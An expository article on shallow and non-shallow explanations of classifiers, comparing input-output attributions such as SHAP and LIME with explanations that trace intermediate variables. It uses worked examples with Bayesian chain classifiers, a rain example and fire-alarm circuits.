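# Shallow and Non-Shallow Explanations of Classifiers: Input-Output Links and Chains of Internal Variables

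## What the two kinds of explanation link together

A classifier is a program that takes a description of something and assigns it to a category, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a set of symptoms to a disease. An explanation of its output is an account of why a given input led to a given category. A shallow explanation links the inputs directly to the output. A non-shallow explanation also includes intermediate quantities that the classifier computed, and shows which of them were used to compute which others.

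The inputs are the variables whose values somebody supplies, such as a patient's temperature. The output is the variable whose value the user wants to know, usually a label. Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible label and return the most probable one. Many also have intermediate variables, which the classifier computes from its inputs and then uses to compute its output. For example, a diagnostic program might first estimate whether the patient has an infection and use that estimate to choose a disease.

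Most of the work on this subject concerns single predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In its example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) compares this kind of explanation to a program's execution trace, the record of what the program did at each step. A full trace would be accurate, but almost nobody could read it, because even one picture takes ResNet, a popular image classifier, about ten billion arithmetic operations. Any usable explanation therefore leaves out most of the computation, and shallow explanations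 leave out everything between the inputs and the output.

### Counting links

We can picture an explanation as a graph, with a point for each variable and an arrow for each influence. An influence is a directed link from one variable to a second that the model computes from the first. A path is a sequence of arrows, each starting where the previous one ends, and its length is the number of arrows.

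An explanation is shallow if every link runs directly from an input to an output. It is non-shallow if at least one path has two or more links and so passes through an intermediate variable. A non-shallow explanation may still omit most of the intermediate variables. The total number of links doesn't matter, so an explanation that links 72 inputs directly to one output is still shallow.

In machine learning, "deep" and "shallow" also describe how many layers a neural network has. That is a property of the model, and a deep model can have a shallow explanation. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues explained outputs of Inception, a deep image network from Google, by highlighting the regions of the picture that counted towards each predicted class, without showing anything inside the network.

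The vocabulary comes from Emanuele Albini, Antonio Rago, Pietro Baroni and Francesca Toni. In *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2020), Albini, Rago and colleagues observed that the simplest Bayesian classifiers produce shallow graphs of influences, while classifiers with several labels may produce non-shallow ones. Later that year, Rago, Albini and colleagues gave the definition by path length in a footnote to a preprint, *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*. In the 2021 conference version, which has the same title, Albini, Rago and colleagues switched to calling their own explanations "deep, rather than shallow".

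Shallow explanations of neural networks are usually called "flat". Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, use the word for explanations that mention only input features. They count a method as flat even when it reports interactions between inputs, because an interaction pairs two inputs without including any internal variable between them and the output.

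### Bayesian networks, naive Bayes and chains

The formal definitions were written for Bayesian network classifiers, which are also convenient for examples because their intermediate variables have names. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. The variables whose arrows point at a variable are its parents, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete set of values:

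P(z₁, …, zₙ) = P(z₁ | parents of z₁) × … × P(zₙ | parents of zₙ)

To use the network as a classifier, one fixes the input values and computes the most probable value of the class variable given those inputs.

The simplest version is the naive Bayes classifier, which Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, date to 1960. It has one class variable, with an arrow to each input and no other arrows. This structure treats the inputs as independent of one another once the class is given. In their course notes, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Bayesian Classifiers*, write the resulting probability of a class y as

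P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/Z) × P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y)

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all the classes sum to one. The independence assumption is crude, but it saves a great deal of estimation: the number of probabilities to learn grows in proportion to the number of inputs, where it would otherwise grow exponentially.

With two classes, it is easier to work in odds, the probability of one class divided by the probability of the other. Z cancels, leaving the prior odds (the odds before any input is known) times one factor for each input. If low pressure is nine times as common on rainy days as on dry ones, observing low pressure multiplies the odds of rain by 9. A naive Bayes classifier links each input directly to the class, with no intermediate variables.

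In a naive Bayes network, the arrows go from the class to the inputs, but the classifier works out the class from the inputs. Rago and colleagues therefore reverse the arrows, so that an arrow from a class c to a variable x becomes an influence from x to c. These influences describe how the classifier computes and need not match causes in the world. According to bnlearn's *Bayesian network classifiers*, part of the documentation for a statistics package, the structure of such classifiers is chosen for predictive accuracy, and their arrows do not reflect the causal structure of the phenomenon in any meaningful way.

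Chain classifiers introduce intermediate variables. They are used for tasks that require several labels at once, such as assigning a document to more than one topic. A chain classifier uses the label predicted by one classifier as an additional input to another, whereas training a separate classifier for each label ignores any connection between the labels. In the basic form, the first classifier picks the most probable value of its label given the inputs, the next picks the most probable value of its label given the inputs and the first label, and so on down the chain.

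In a classifier chain, an early label can make a later one easier to predict. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, illustrate this with XOR, the function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No classifier that only adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold can compute XOR from the two bits alone. If the chain first predicts OR, which equals 1 when at least one bit is 1, a weighted sum is enough, because twice the OR label minus both bits equals 1 when exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Read and colleagues liken the earlier labels to the hidden nodes of a neural network, except that the training data already contain values for the labels. A wrong early label can also cause errors in later ones.

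To decide which labels each classifier takes as input, Sucar, Bielza and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-label classification with Bayesian network-based chain classifiers*, learn a Bayesian network over the labels from data. Each classifier then receives the original inputs plus its label's parents in that network. Rago and colleagues use a variant in which every label has its own naive Bayes classifier, whose inputs are the variables that the label's arrows point to. If the user only wants the last label, the earlier ones are intermediate variables.

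### SHAP and LIME

SHAP and LIME are the standard examples of shallow explanation. Both methods produce attributions, which are numbers that represent how much a variable contributed to an output.

SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. To apply it to a classifier, imagine introducing the inputs one at a time and recording how much the prediction changes when each arrives. The change usually depends on which inputs are already present, so the Shapley value of an input is its average added contribution over all possible orders. For n inputs, with v(S) standing for the prediction when only the inputs in the set S are present, the value for input i is

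φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The formula is silent on what it means for an input to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the main options. One can replace the absent inputs with their values in a fixed baseline, a reference input against which the attribution is measured. One can average over many reference values, or average only over cases that agree with the inputs already present. The two kinds of average are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent of one another, and otherwise the Shapley values can differ as well.

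Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They take v(S) to be the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S. With no inputs known, this is the average prediction, which they call the base value. The SHAP values of all the inputs add up to the gap between the base value and the actual prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive form that meet three conditions: they add up to this gap, they give zero to a missing input, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. Exact calculation is slow because each extra input doubles the number of sets to consider, so SHAP software estimates the values. One version, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for different sets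 of present inputs, usually assuming that the inputs are independent.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. It first describes the input in terms a person can read, such as which words a text contains. It then makes many copies with some of those words removed at random, runs the classifier on each copy, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the results using only a few words, and presents the model's coefficients as the explanation. Rago and colleagues note that LIME's default settings require 5,000 predictions to explain one. Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP needs access to the classifier's internals, so both work on almost any model, and their explanations link only inputs to outputs.

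### A worked example: rain and staying in

Rago and colleagues illustrate their method with a small chain classifier that predicts whether it is raining and whether to play outside. The version below keeps their links but has rounder numbers, two values for every variable, and "stay in" as the output. One naive Bayes classifier predicts rain from pressure and temperature. Another predicts "stay in" from wind, temperature and the predicted rain label. Both start from prior odds of 1, and each input value multiplies the odds as follows.

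| Variable and value | Odds of rain | Odds of "stay in" |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure / high pressure | × 9 / × 1/9 | not used |
| Mild / hot | × 1/2 / × 2 | × 1/2 / × 2 |
| Low wind / high wind | not used | × 1/2 / × 2 |
| Rain / no rain (predicted label) | | × 6 / × 1/6 |

On a day with low wind, mild temperature and low pressure, the odds of rain are 1 × 9 × 1/2 = 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 0.82, so the label is "rain". The odds of "stay in" are then 1 × 6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.5, a probability of 0.60, so the classifier returns "stay in". The second step uses only the label "rain", not its probability, so rain multiplies the odds of staying in by 6 whether its probability was 0.82 or 0.95.

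The same arithmetic gives the results for all eight possible inputs.

| Pressure | Temperature | Wind | Probability of rain | Rain label | Probability of "stay in" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | mild | low | 0.82 | rain | 0.60 | stay in |
| low | mild | high | 0.82 | rain | 0.86 | stay in |
| low | hot | low | 0.95 | rain | 0.86 | stay in |
| low | hot | high | 0.95 | rain | 0.96 | stay in |
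| high | mild | low | 0.05 | no rain | 0.04 | go out |
| high | mild | high | 0.05 | no rain | 0.14 | go out |
| high | hot | low | 0.18 | no rain | 0.14 | go out |
| high | hot | high | 0.18 | no rain | 0.40 | go out |

For a shallow explanation of the first row, one can compute exact Shapley values for the probability of "stay in". Suppose all eight inputs are equally likely, so that the average prediction is 0.50 and the inputs are independent. Introducing wind, then temperature, then pressure moves the prediction from 0.50 to 0.41, to 0.32 and up to 0.60, which credits pressure with 0.28. If pressure comes first, it raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.82 and gets credit for 0.32. Averaging over all six orders gives three links:

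- low pressure → stay in: +0.306
- low wind → stay in: −0.103
- mild temperature → stay in: −0.103

The three numbers sum to 0.10, the gap between 0.50 and 0.60.

A non-shallow explanation of the same prediction has five links, shown here with the factor that each applies to the odds of its target:

- low pressure → rain: × 9
- mild temperature → rain: × 1/2
- rain → stay in: × 6
- low wind → stay in: × 1/2
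- mild temperature → stay in: × 1/2

Pressure is linked to the output through rain, in a path of two links. Temperature is linked to the output both through rain and directly. The figures in the two lists are on different scales because the Shapley values add up to a change in probability, while the factors multiply odds. A non-shallow explanation does not have to use numbers. Rago and colleagues give each link a label, such as support or attack.

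## When input-output links match the structure of the model

The two explanations of the rain example, one with three links and one with five, draw on different sets of candidate links. Rago and colleagues define both sets using only the network and the choice of outputs, before any method assigns a number or label to a link. We can therefore ask when the two sets are the same and what goes wrong when they differ.

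### The two sets

In their notation, a Bayesian network classifier has a set O of inputs and a set C of class variables, and X stands for both together. The set D holds the dependencies: the pair (c, x) is in D if the network has an arrow from c to x. The full set of influences reverses every dependency that starts at a class variable:

I = {(x, c) : x ∈ X, c ∈ C and (c, x) ∈ D}

Here x can be an input or another class variable, which is how intermediate variables get into the explanation.

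For the input-output set, the user first designates some class variables as outputs. Call these Cₒ. The set then pairs every input with every output:

Iᵢₒ = O × Cₒ

D does not appear in this second definition, so the set is the same for every classifier with those inputs and outputs, whatever arrows it has.

### When the two sets are equal

Rago and colleagues show that I = Iᵢₒ exactly when D = Cₒ × O, that is, when the network has an arrow from each designated output to every input and no other arrows.

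One direction is immediate. Suppose D = Cₒ × O. Then (x, c) is in I exactly when (c, x) is in D, that is, when c is an output and x is an input. Hence I = O × Cₒ.

For the other direction, suppose I = O × Cₒ. By the definition of I, an arrow runs from a class variable c to a variable x exactly when (x, c) is in I, which means that x is an input and c is an output. The arrows that start at class variables are therefore the pairs in Cₒ × O. If no arrow starts at an input, there are no other arrows, so D = Cₒ × O.

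That last "if" does not always hold, and the short proof by Rago and colleagues does not state it as a condition. Their chain classifiers satisfy it because their only inputs are the variables that have no outgoing arrows. In other networks an arrow can start at an input, and then the two sets can be equal even though D contains more than Cₒ × O.

A naive Bayes classifier with class variable c passes the test, since D = {c} × O. Separate naive Bayes classifiers with the same inputs also pass, as long as the user designates all their labels as outputs. But a naive Bayes classifier fails if the list of inputs includes a variable it does not use, since Iᵢₒ has a pair for that variable and I does not.

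In the rain example, the input-output links don't match the structure of the model. The network has arrows from "stay in" to wind, temperature and rain, and from rain to temperature and pressure. To match with "stay in" as the only output, it would need exactly three arrows, from "stay in" to wind, temperature and pressure. It lacks the arrow from "stay in" to pressure and has three extra ones, from "stay in" to rain and from rain to temperature and pressure. The table lists both sets of links.

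| Link | Full set | Input-output set for "stay in" | Input-output set for "stay in" and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| wind → stay in | yes | yes | yes |
| temperature → stay in | yes | yes | yes |
| pressure → stay in | no | yes | yes |
| rain → stay in | yes | no | no |
| temperature → rain | yes | no | yes |
| pressure → rain | yes | no | yes |
| wind → rain | no | no | yes |

### What goes wrong in the rain example

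If "stay in" is the only output, the explanation leaves out rain and its three links. The remaining links don't show that the classifier predicts rain, or that this prediction decides whether it outputs "stay in". On the day with low wind, mild temperature and low pressure, changing only the label from "rain" to "no rain" would cut the probability of staying in from 0.60 to 0.04.

The share of a model's influences that input-output sets leave out varies widely. In Child, a medical diagnosis network that Rago and colleagues used in their experiments, 64% of the influences run from one class variable to another. In Asia, a smaller network, the share is 62.5%. An input-output set can't contain any of these links, whichever outputs the user picks. In Rago and colleagues' classifier for the Emotions dataset, the share is only 1.1%, because the classifier has 72 inputs and just six labels. For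 a model like that, the input-output set for all six labels is nearly complete.

The shallow explanation has the opposite problem with pressure, where it includes a link that the model lacks. It puts +0.306 on an arrow directly from pressure to the output, but pressure affects the output only through the predicted rain label. If someone replaced that label with a forecast from the weather service, pressure would no longer affect the output, and readers couldn't infer this from the arrow.

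Temperature acts both directly and through rain, and the input-output set combines both effects in one link. In the rounded version of the example, temperature changes the probability of rain but never the label, so its whole effect on the output is direct. In the original version by Rago and colleagues, raising the temperature from medium to high at high pressure changes the label from "no rain" to "rain". The link from temperature to "stay in" looks the same in both versions. Separating a variable's direct and indirect effects requires a graph that shows both routes.

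Declaring rain a second output restores temperature → rain and pressure → rain, but not rain → stay in, because rain is still not an input. It also leaves the false link from pressure to "stay in". Shapley values can't supply the missing link either. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that, under the Shapley axioms, the attributions for a model with several outputs must split into a separate set for each output, so the user gets one explanation of rain and another of staying in, with nothing to connect them.

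The remedy also adds a link from wind to rain, which was in neither set before. The naive Bayes classifier for rain takes only temperature and pressure as inputs, so wind cannot affect its result.

### How wind gets credit for rain

Including wind → rain among the candidate links does no harm by itself, because a method that gives the link a value of zero describes the classifier correctly. Some methods do this and others don't. The error occurs when the input-output set includes the link and the method gives it a nonzero value.

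On a day with high wind, mild temperature and low pressure, the predicted probability of rain is 0.82, compared with an average of 0.50 over the eight equally likely inputs. If the inputs are independent, introducing wind never changes the prediction, so wind's exact Shapley value is zero.

Suppose that in the data high wind always comes with low pressure, and low wind with high pressure, while temperature is independent of both. Suppose also that we average only over cases that agree with the inputs already introduced, as Lundberg and Lee proposed. Once we know that wind is high, every remaining case has low pressure, so the expected probability of rain rises just as if we had observed the pressure itself, and introducing pressure afterwards adds nothing. Whichever of the two comes first gets all the credit, and since each comes first in half of the orders, each gets half.

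| Input | Inputs varied independently | Conditioned on the correlated data |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure → rain | +0.383 | +0.191 |
| High wind → rain | 0 | +0.191 |
| Mild temperature → rain | −0.065 | −0.065 |

The classifier is the same in both columns, and both add up to a gap of 0.32, so checking the total would not reveal a problem.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate the problem with a minimal model that has two binary inputs and returns the first. The second input is always a copy of the first. Conditional Shapley values give the unused copy half the credit, while Shapley values computed without conditioning give it none. Janzing and colleagues point out that the conditional result is consistent with the guarantee that an irrelevant player gets zero, because that guarantee applies to v(S), the function that assigns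 a prediction to each set of present inputs. With conditioning, v(S) changes when the copy enters, although the model ignores the copy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) accordingly restricts the guarantee for conditional values to independent features.

Janzing and colleagues solve this by distinguishing the features of an object in the world from the values fed into the program. Wind and pressure may go together outdoors, but one can still type high wind and high pressure into the classifier. Doing so is an intervention that breaks the correlation. They show that the expected output under such an intervention is the average over the absent inputs without conditioning on the present ones. Lundberg and Lee had used that average as an approximation, justified by assuming independence. If Janzing and colleagues are right, it was the correct quantity, and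 attempts to improve on it by modelling the correlations made the explanations worse.

Shapley values can also give credit to inputs that an ordinary model doesn't use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model to ten measurements from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Shapley values conditioned on the training data still gave credit to the seven unused variables, while the version that replaces absent inputs with baseline values gave them zero.

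Correlation may not be the only cause here. Conditioning on the training data means averaging over the patients who share the values already introduced. If no other patient has exactly the same measurement, the average includes only that patient, and whichever variable is introduced first gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to make every value unique gives all ten variables identical attributions.

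There is a case for using the conditional values. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses them, and cites the view that they measure how much the model depends on the information a feature carries, not whether the feature appears in the formula. It also notes that the alternative evaluates the model on combinations of feature values that may be impossible. In our example, the classifier will probably predict rain when wind is high, so +0.191 is a reasonable answer to "what can I infer about the prediction from the wind?" But the model does not use wind to compute its prediction, so wind does not influence the prediction, however informative it may be.

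Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort out such disputes in *Null importance* by asking what an importance score of zero is supposed to mean in each method. A feature is functionally null if changing it alone never changes the prediction. It is marginally null if it is statistically independent of the outcome, which in some applications is the prediction itself. With the correlated data, wind is functionally null for the rain prediction but not marginally null. Raskutti and colleagues conclude that one should not substitute one method for another, or benchmark them against each other, unless they target the same kind of null.

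The choice between the two versions of Shapley values matters most when someone wants to show that a model ignores a variable. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a fairness audit of a model that ignores a certain feature, as it is supposed to. Conditional Shapley values could still give that feature substantial credit and lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model uses it. Another auditor may care about demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of a protected attribute. Raskutti and colleagues observe that this is a marginal null, which a model can violate without using the attribute. Neither auditor learns much from a Shapley value without knowing how it treats absent inputs. Sarpong and Commey call a Shapley value reported without that information underdetermined, because the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor for some models with perfectly correlated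 features.

Rago and colleagues report that LIME gave wind a negative contribution to rain, which they say makes little sense given the structure of the classifier. Correlation in the data is unlikely to be the cause. According to Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, LIME's standard version for tables of data samples each feature independently, so the samples don't preserve correlations from the training set. They also prove that the weight of a feature the model doesn't use approaches zero as the number of samples grows. The weight depends on the difference between two weighted averages of the model's output, one over the samples that share the feature's current value and the other over all samples, and these averages are equal for an unused feature.

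With a finite sample they are only approximately equal, because part of what the fitted linear model fails to capture can correlate with an unused feature by chance. In the rounded version of the example, the linear model captures everything. Low pressure adds about 0.77 to the probability of rain and hot weather adds about 0.13, whatever the other input is, so wind should get a weight of zero or very close to it. In the original version, with the probabilities that Rago and colleagues list, going from medium to high temperature at high pressure raises the probability of rain from about 0.2 to over 0.9. At low pressure the probability is already 0.97 and can hardly rise. No sum of separate effects fits this pattern, so wind could get a small spurious weight.

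Sampling noise is therefore the most likely cause, although Garreau and von Luxburg prove their result for continuous features and the example has categorical ones, which LIME samples slightly differently. Rerunning LIME with different random seeds would help to test this, since noise should change sign from run to run. Rago and colleagues set the seed to 0 in all their experiments, which makes a result repeatable but does not reduce the noise. Their rule also labels any negative value an attack and any positive value a support, so even a tiny error produces a labelled link.

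LIME can also miss a link that exists. It divides each continuous feature into ranges, four by default. Garreau and von Luxburg applied it to a linear model that used all ten of its features, at an input near the middle of the data. Changing from four ranges to five brought every weight in LIME's explanation close to zero. The error was entirely in LIME's estimate, so a correct set of candidate links would not have prevented it.

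Explanations of image classifiers can have the same fault as the wind link, and here it is harder to defend. GradCAM and related methods produce heat maps meant to show which parts of a picture mattered to the prediction. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) tested them on a network that cannot use the lower part of the picture. Every method tested except HiResCAM highlighted areas in that part. The paper also proves that for a simple untrained network with random weights, GradCAM's map is positive on average even in the unused area. An untrained network has not learned any associations, so one can't defend these positive values as a measure of the information in that area.

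### What the full set of influences leaves out

The full set describes the chain classifiers of Rago and colleagues well, but it does not completely describe every Bayesian network classifier. They acknowledge that it neglects dependencies between inputs. These occur in tree-augmented naive Bayes classifiers, which have an arrow from the class to every input and also arrows between inputs.

Suppose a classifier predicts rain from two barometers, and the second always shows the same reading as the first. Naive Bayes treats the readings as separate evidence, so if one low reading multiplies the odds of rain by 9, two multiply them by 9 × 9 = 81. A tree-augmented classifier with an arrow from the first barometer to the second accounts for the copying, so the second reading contributes a factor of 1 and the odds rise only ninefold. Both classifiers have the same full set of influences, one link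 from each barometer to rain, and this set equals the input-output set. In the tree-augmented classifier, the two sets are equal although D is larger than Cₒ × O. Its links are all correct, but they don't show that the effect of one reading depends on the other.

Arrows from an input to a class variable cause a more serious omission in the full set. Suppose the network has an arrow from season to rain, and the classifier uses the season to predict rain. The full set reverses only the arrows that start at class variables, so it omits season → rain. The input-output set contains this link and is the better description in this case.

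Some classifiers also draw inferences between variables that no arrow joins. Rago and colleagues mention that classifiers based on Markov blankets (a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents) may need other forms of influence. In their own example, the naive Bayes classifier for rain does not take wind as an input, but the network has arrows from "stay in" to both wind and rain, so each carries information about the other in the joint distribution. With the rounded numbers, and no other input known, high wind makes staying in more likely, which raises the probability of rain from 0.50 to 0.62. A program that applied the rules of probability to the whole network would use this information, so wind → rain would be a correct link for that program and would belong in the full set of influences.

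## Classifiers with the same outputs and different workings

Two classifiers can return the same output for every input and still compute it through different intermediate variables. Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so they are identical for both classifiers if absent inputs are treated the same way. Researchers disagree about whether this is a strength or a defect.

### Implementation invariance

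Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, require attribution methods to have implementation invariance. A method has this property if it always gives identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, which are networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs.

They give two reasons why networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't refer to how the network computes the output. Second, in practice, a network often has more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so two training runs can produce different parameters but the same function. If the attributions differed too, they would partly reflect chance differences between the training runs.

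Their example uses two small networks with inputs x₁ and x₂:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The networks subtract the 1 at different stages, but their outputs are always equal. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through a network by comparing each neuron's value with its value at the baseline. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, it gives x₁ and x₂ credit of 1.5 and −0.5 in f, but 2 and −1 in g. In f, the input to the final max rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) but its output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In g, the first max has already cut the contribution of x₁ from 3 to 2, and the final max passes everything on. Users seem unlikely to want to know about this difference.

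*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly argues that without implementation invariance, attributions may carry information about a model's architecture. According to Rago and colleagues, shallow explanations lack this kind of information. They call it undesirable that a Bayesian network classifier and a neural network performing the same task could receive identical explanations "despite completely different underpinnings". They want explanations to give insight into how a model functions.

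Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation faithful to a model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. An accurate diagram of a model's intermediate variables could then count as unfaithful because another model computes the same function without them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead requires a faithful explanation to match the model's internal mechanisms as well as its input-output behaviour.

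Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of an explanation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wrote about attributing outputs to inputs, and acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed the logic the network uses. A small example helps show which questions depend on this logic.

### Two ways to compute the same function

Suppose Y is a fire alarm, C is a smoke detector, and A and B are heat sensors. Each is 1 when on and 0 when off.

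- Model 1 computes M = A and B, then Y = M or C.
- Model 2 computes N = A or C and K = B or C, then Y = N and K.

In both models, the alarm sounds exactly when there is smoke or both heat sensors are on, so they give the same output for all eight inputs.

We compare the input A = B = C = 1 with a baseline of all zeros. If we change the inputs from 0 to 1 one at a time, the alarm switches on as soon as C is 1 or A and B are both 1. C switches it on in four of the six possible orders, A only in the order B, A, C, and B only in the order A, B, C. The Shapley values in both models are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C.

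Intervening to set the intermediate variable M to 0 leaves Y at 1, because C is enough to keep the alarm on. Setting the intermediate variable N to 0 changes Y to 0, because in Model 2 Y is 1 only when N and K are both 1. The table shows what happens over all eight inputs when a part breaks and stays at one value.

| Fault | What the alarm now computes | Wrong outputs, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, M stuck at 0 | C | 1 |
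| Model 1, M stuck at 1 | always on | 3 |
| Model 2, N stuck at 0 | always off | 5 |
| Model 2, N stuck at 1 | B or C | 1 |

Edits also affect the two models differently. Suppose an engineer wants to take the smoke detector out of service. In Model 1, removing the link from C to Y is enough, and it leaves an alarm that computes "A and B". In Model 2, C feeds both N and K. If the engineer removes only the link from C to N, the alarm computes "A and (B or C)" and still responds to smoke whenever heat sensor A is on.

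The shared Shapley values are correct for questions about changing inputs, so someone who can only change the inputs, such as a loan applicant who wants a different decision, doesn't need the explanation to include M, N and K. Implementation invariance is a sensible requirement for this purpose. But an engineer cannot use the same values to predict what will happen when a part fails, or when someone edits or retrains it. That requires an explanation that differs between the two models.

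Such an explanation need not reflect every difference in implementation. For instance, reordering the neurons in a layer changes nothing of interest. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any interpretation of a circuit (a part of a network that performs some task) depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so one cannot recover the circuit from the interpretation. Conversely, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several incompatible circuits can fit one network.

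### What logic-based explanations guarantee

Some shallow explanations come with proofs. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs that could change the output if their values changed. A set is minimal if no input can be dropped from it without losing that property. For the alarm with every input on, Model 1 and Model 2 both have the abductive explanations {C} and {A, B} and the contrastive explanations {A, C} and {B, C}.

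The guarantee holds for every possible input, but only if the function stays the same. If M sticks at 0, smoke still guarantees the alarm, but the two heat sensors no longer do. If N sticks at 0, neither smoke nor the two heat sensors guarantee it.

Kelly and Chockler (2025) extend this approach to image classifiers in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. Their causal model has one variable for each pixel, which records whether the pixel is visible or masked, and one output variable, which records whether the class stays the same. They say the model has depth 2, but this count includes the outside circumstances that set the pixels. Each pixel variable links directly to the output, so the explanations are shallow.

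They prove that abductive explanations are equivalent to one of their causal definitions, provided that the causal definition covers all possible inputs. A weaker definition requires only that a set of pixels produce the original class when a fixed value masks everything else. In one of their examples, a small patch of a photograph is enough for the class "ladybug" while the rest is masked, but revealing a few more pixels changes the class to "eft", a young newt.

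Kelly and Chockler also prove that all their versions of the problem are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves them efficiently in every case. Their software therefore ranks the pixels and adds them in order until the model's outputs meet the conditions. This takes about six seconds per image on ResNet50. The patches that suffice for the class cover about 4% of the image on average. The software checks directly that a patch produces the right class under the chosen masking, but the patch may contain unnecessary pixels.

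The paper suggests that these sets of pixels reveal important information about the model's inner workings. That seems too strong, because the algorithm uses only the model's outputs. Given the same settings, it would return the same pixels for any two networks that compute the same function.

The same theory of causation gives different results when the causal model includes intermediate variables. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) describes two pixels, each with a power switch. Pixel 1 lights up whenever its switch is on, and pixel 2 lights up only if its switch is on and pixel 1 is dark. The classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is lit.

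The label, as a function of the switches, is "switch 1 or switch 2". With both switches on and a baseline of both off, each switch has a Shapley value of 1/2, as it would if the pixels were not coupled. The definition of a cause that Chockler and Halpern use distinguishes the two switches, because it lets us hold some variables at their actual values while we change another. Pixel 2 is dark, so we hold it dark and turn off switch 1. The label changes, so switch 1 is a cause. Turning off switch 2 has no effect, whichever variables we hold fixed, because pixel 1 is lit, so switch 2 is not a cause. We could not run this test on a graph that contained only the switches and the label. Chockler and Halpern say that no current approach to explaining image classifiers seems to handle causal connections between pixels.

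### Trained networks with different internals

The alarm models were built as illustrations, but training also produces networks that give the same output on every input and work differently inside. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 small networks to read six bits one at a time and report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Every network reached 100% accuracy on the 64 possible sequences, so they all give the same answers.

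To find out which of the six hidden units carried the odd-or-even information, He and colleagues ran a network on one sequence and replaced the values of some units with values from another sequence. If the later outputs followed the other sequence, those units carried the information. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An explanation based only on the networks' answers could not distinguish them.

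These counts depend on the 90% threshold, so two networks with different counts may differ only slightly. The threshold also affected the counts for five language models with the same GPT-2 architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, each model needed two attention heads (components that move information between words) at a 90% threshold. At 95%, some needed two and others three.

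He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence outputs can provide about a mechanism. They constructed a network with feedback loops and a separate one-way chain whose output probabilities match for every input. Trials that only set the input and read the output can't favour one over the other, however many are run. If the experimenter also records a single internal unit, about 17 trials are enough for expected odds of 20 to 1.

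The practical effects of such differences are easier to see in networks that draw pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by gradient descent, the standard method, to draw the same picture of a skull. These networks are not classifiers, but their outputs are easy to compare because one image shows the output for every input. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network makes the skull's mouth open smoothly, while changes to the other network's weights mostly distort the picture without any such pattern.

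Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, meaning that separate parts handle what could have been a single rule. Model 2 of the alarm has a small version of this problem, since it uses the smoke detector in two places.

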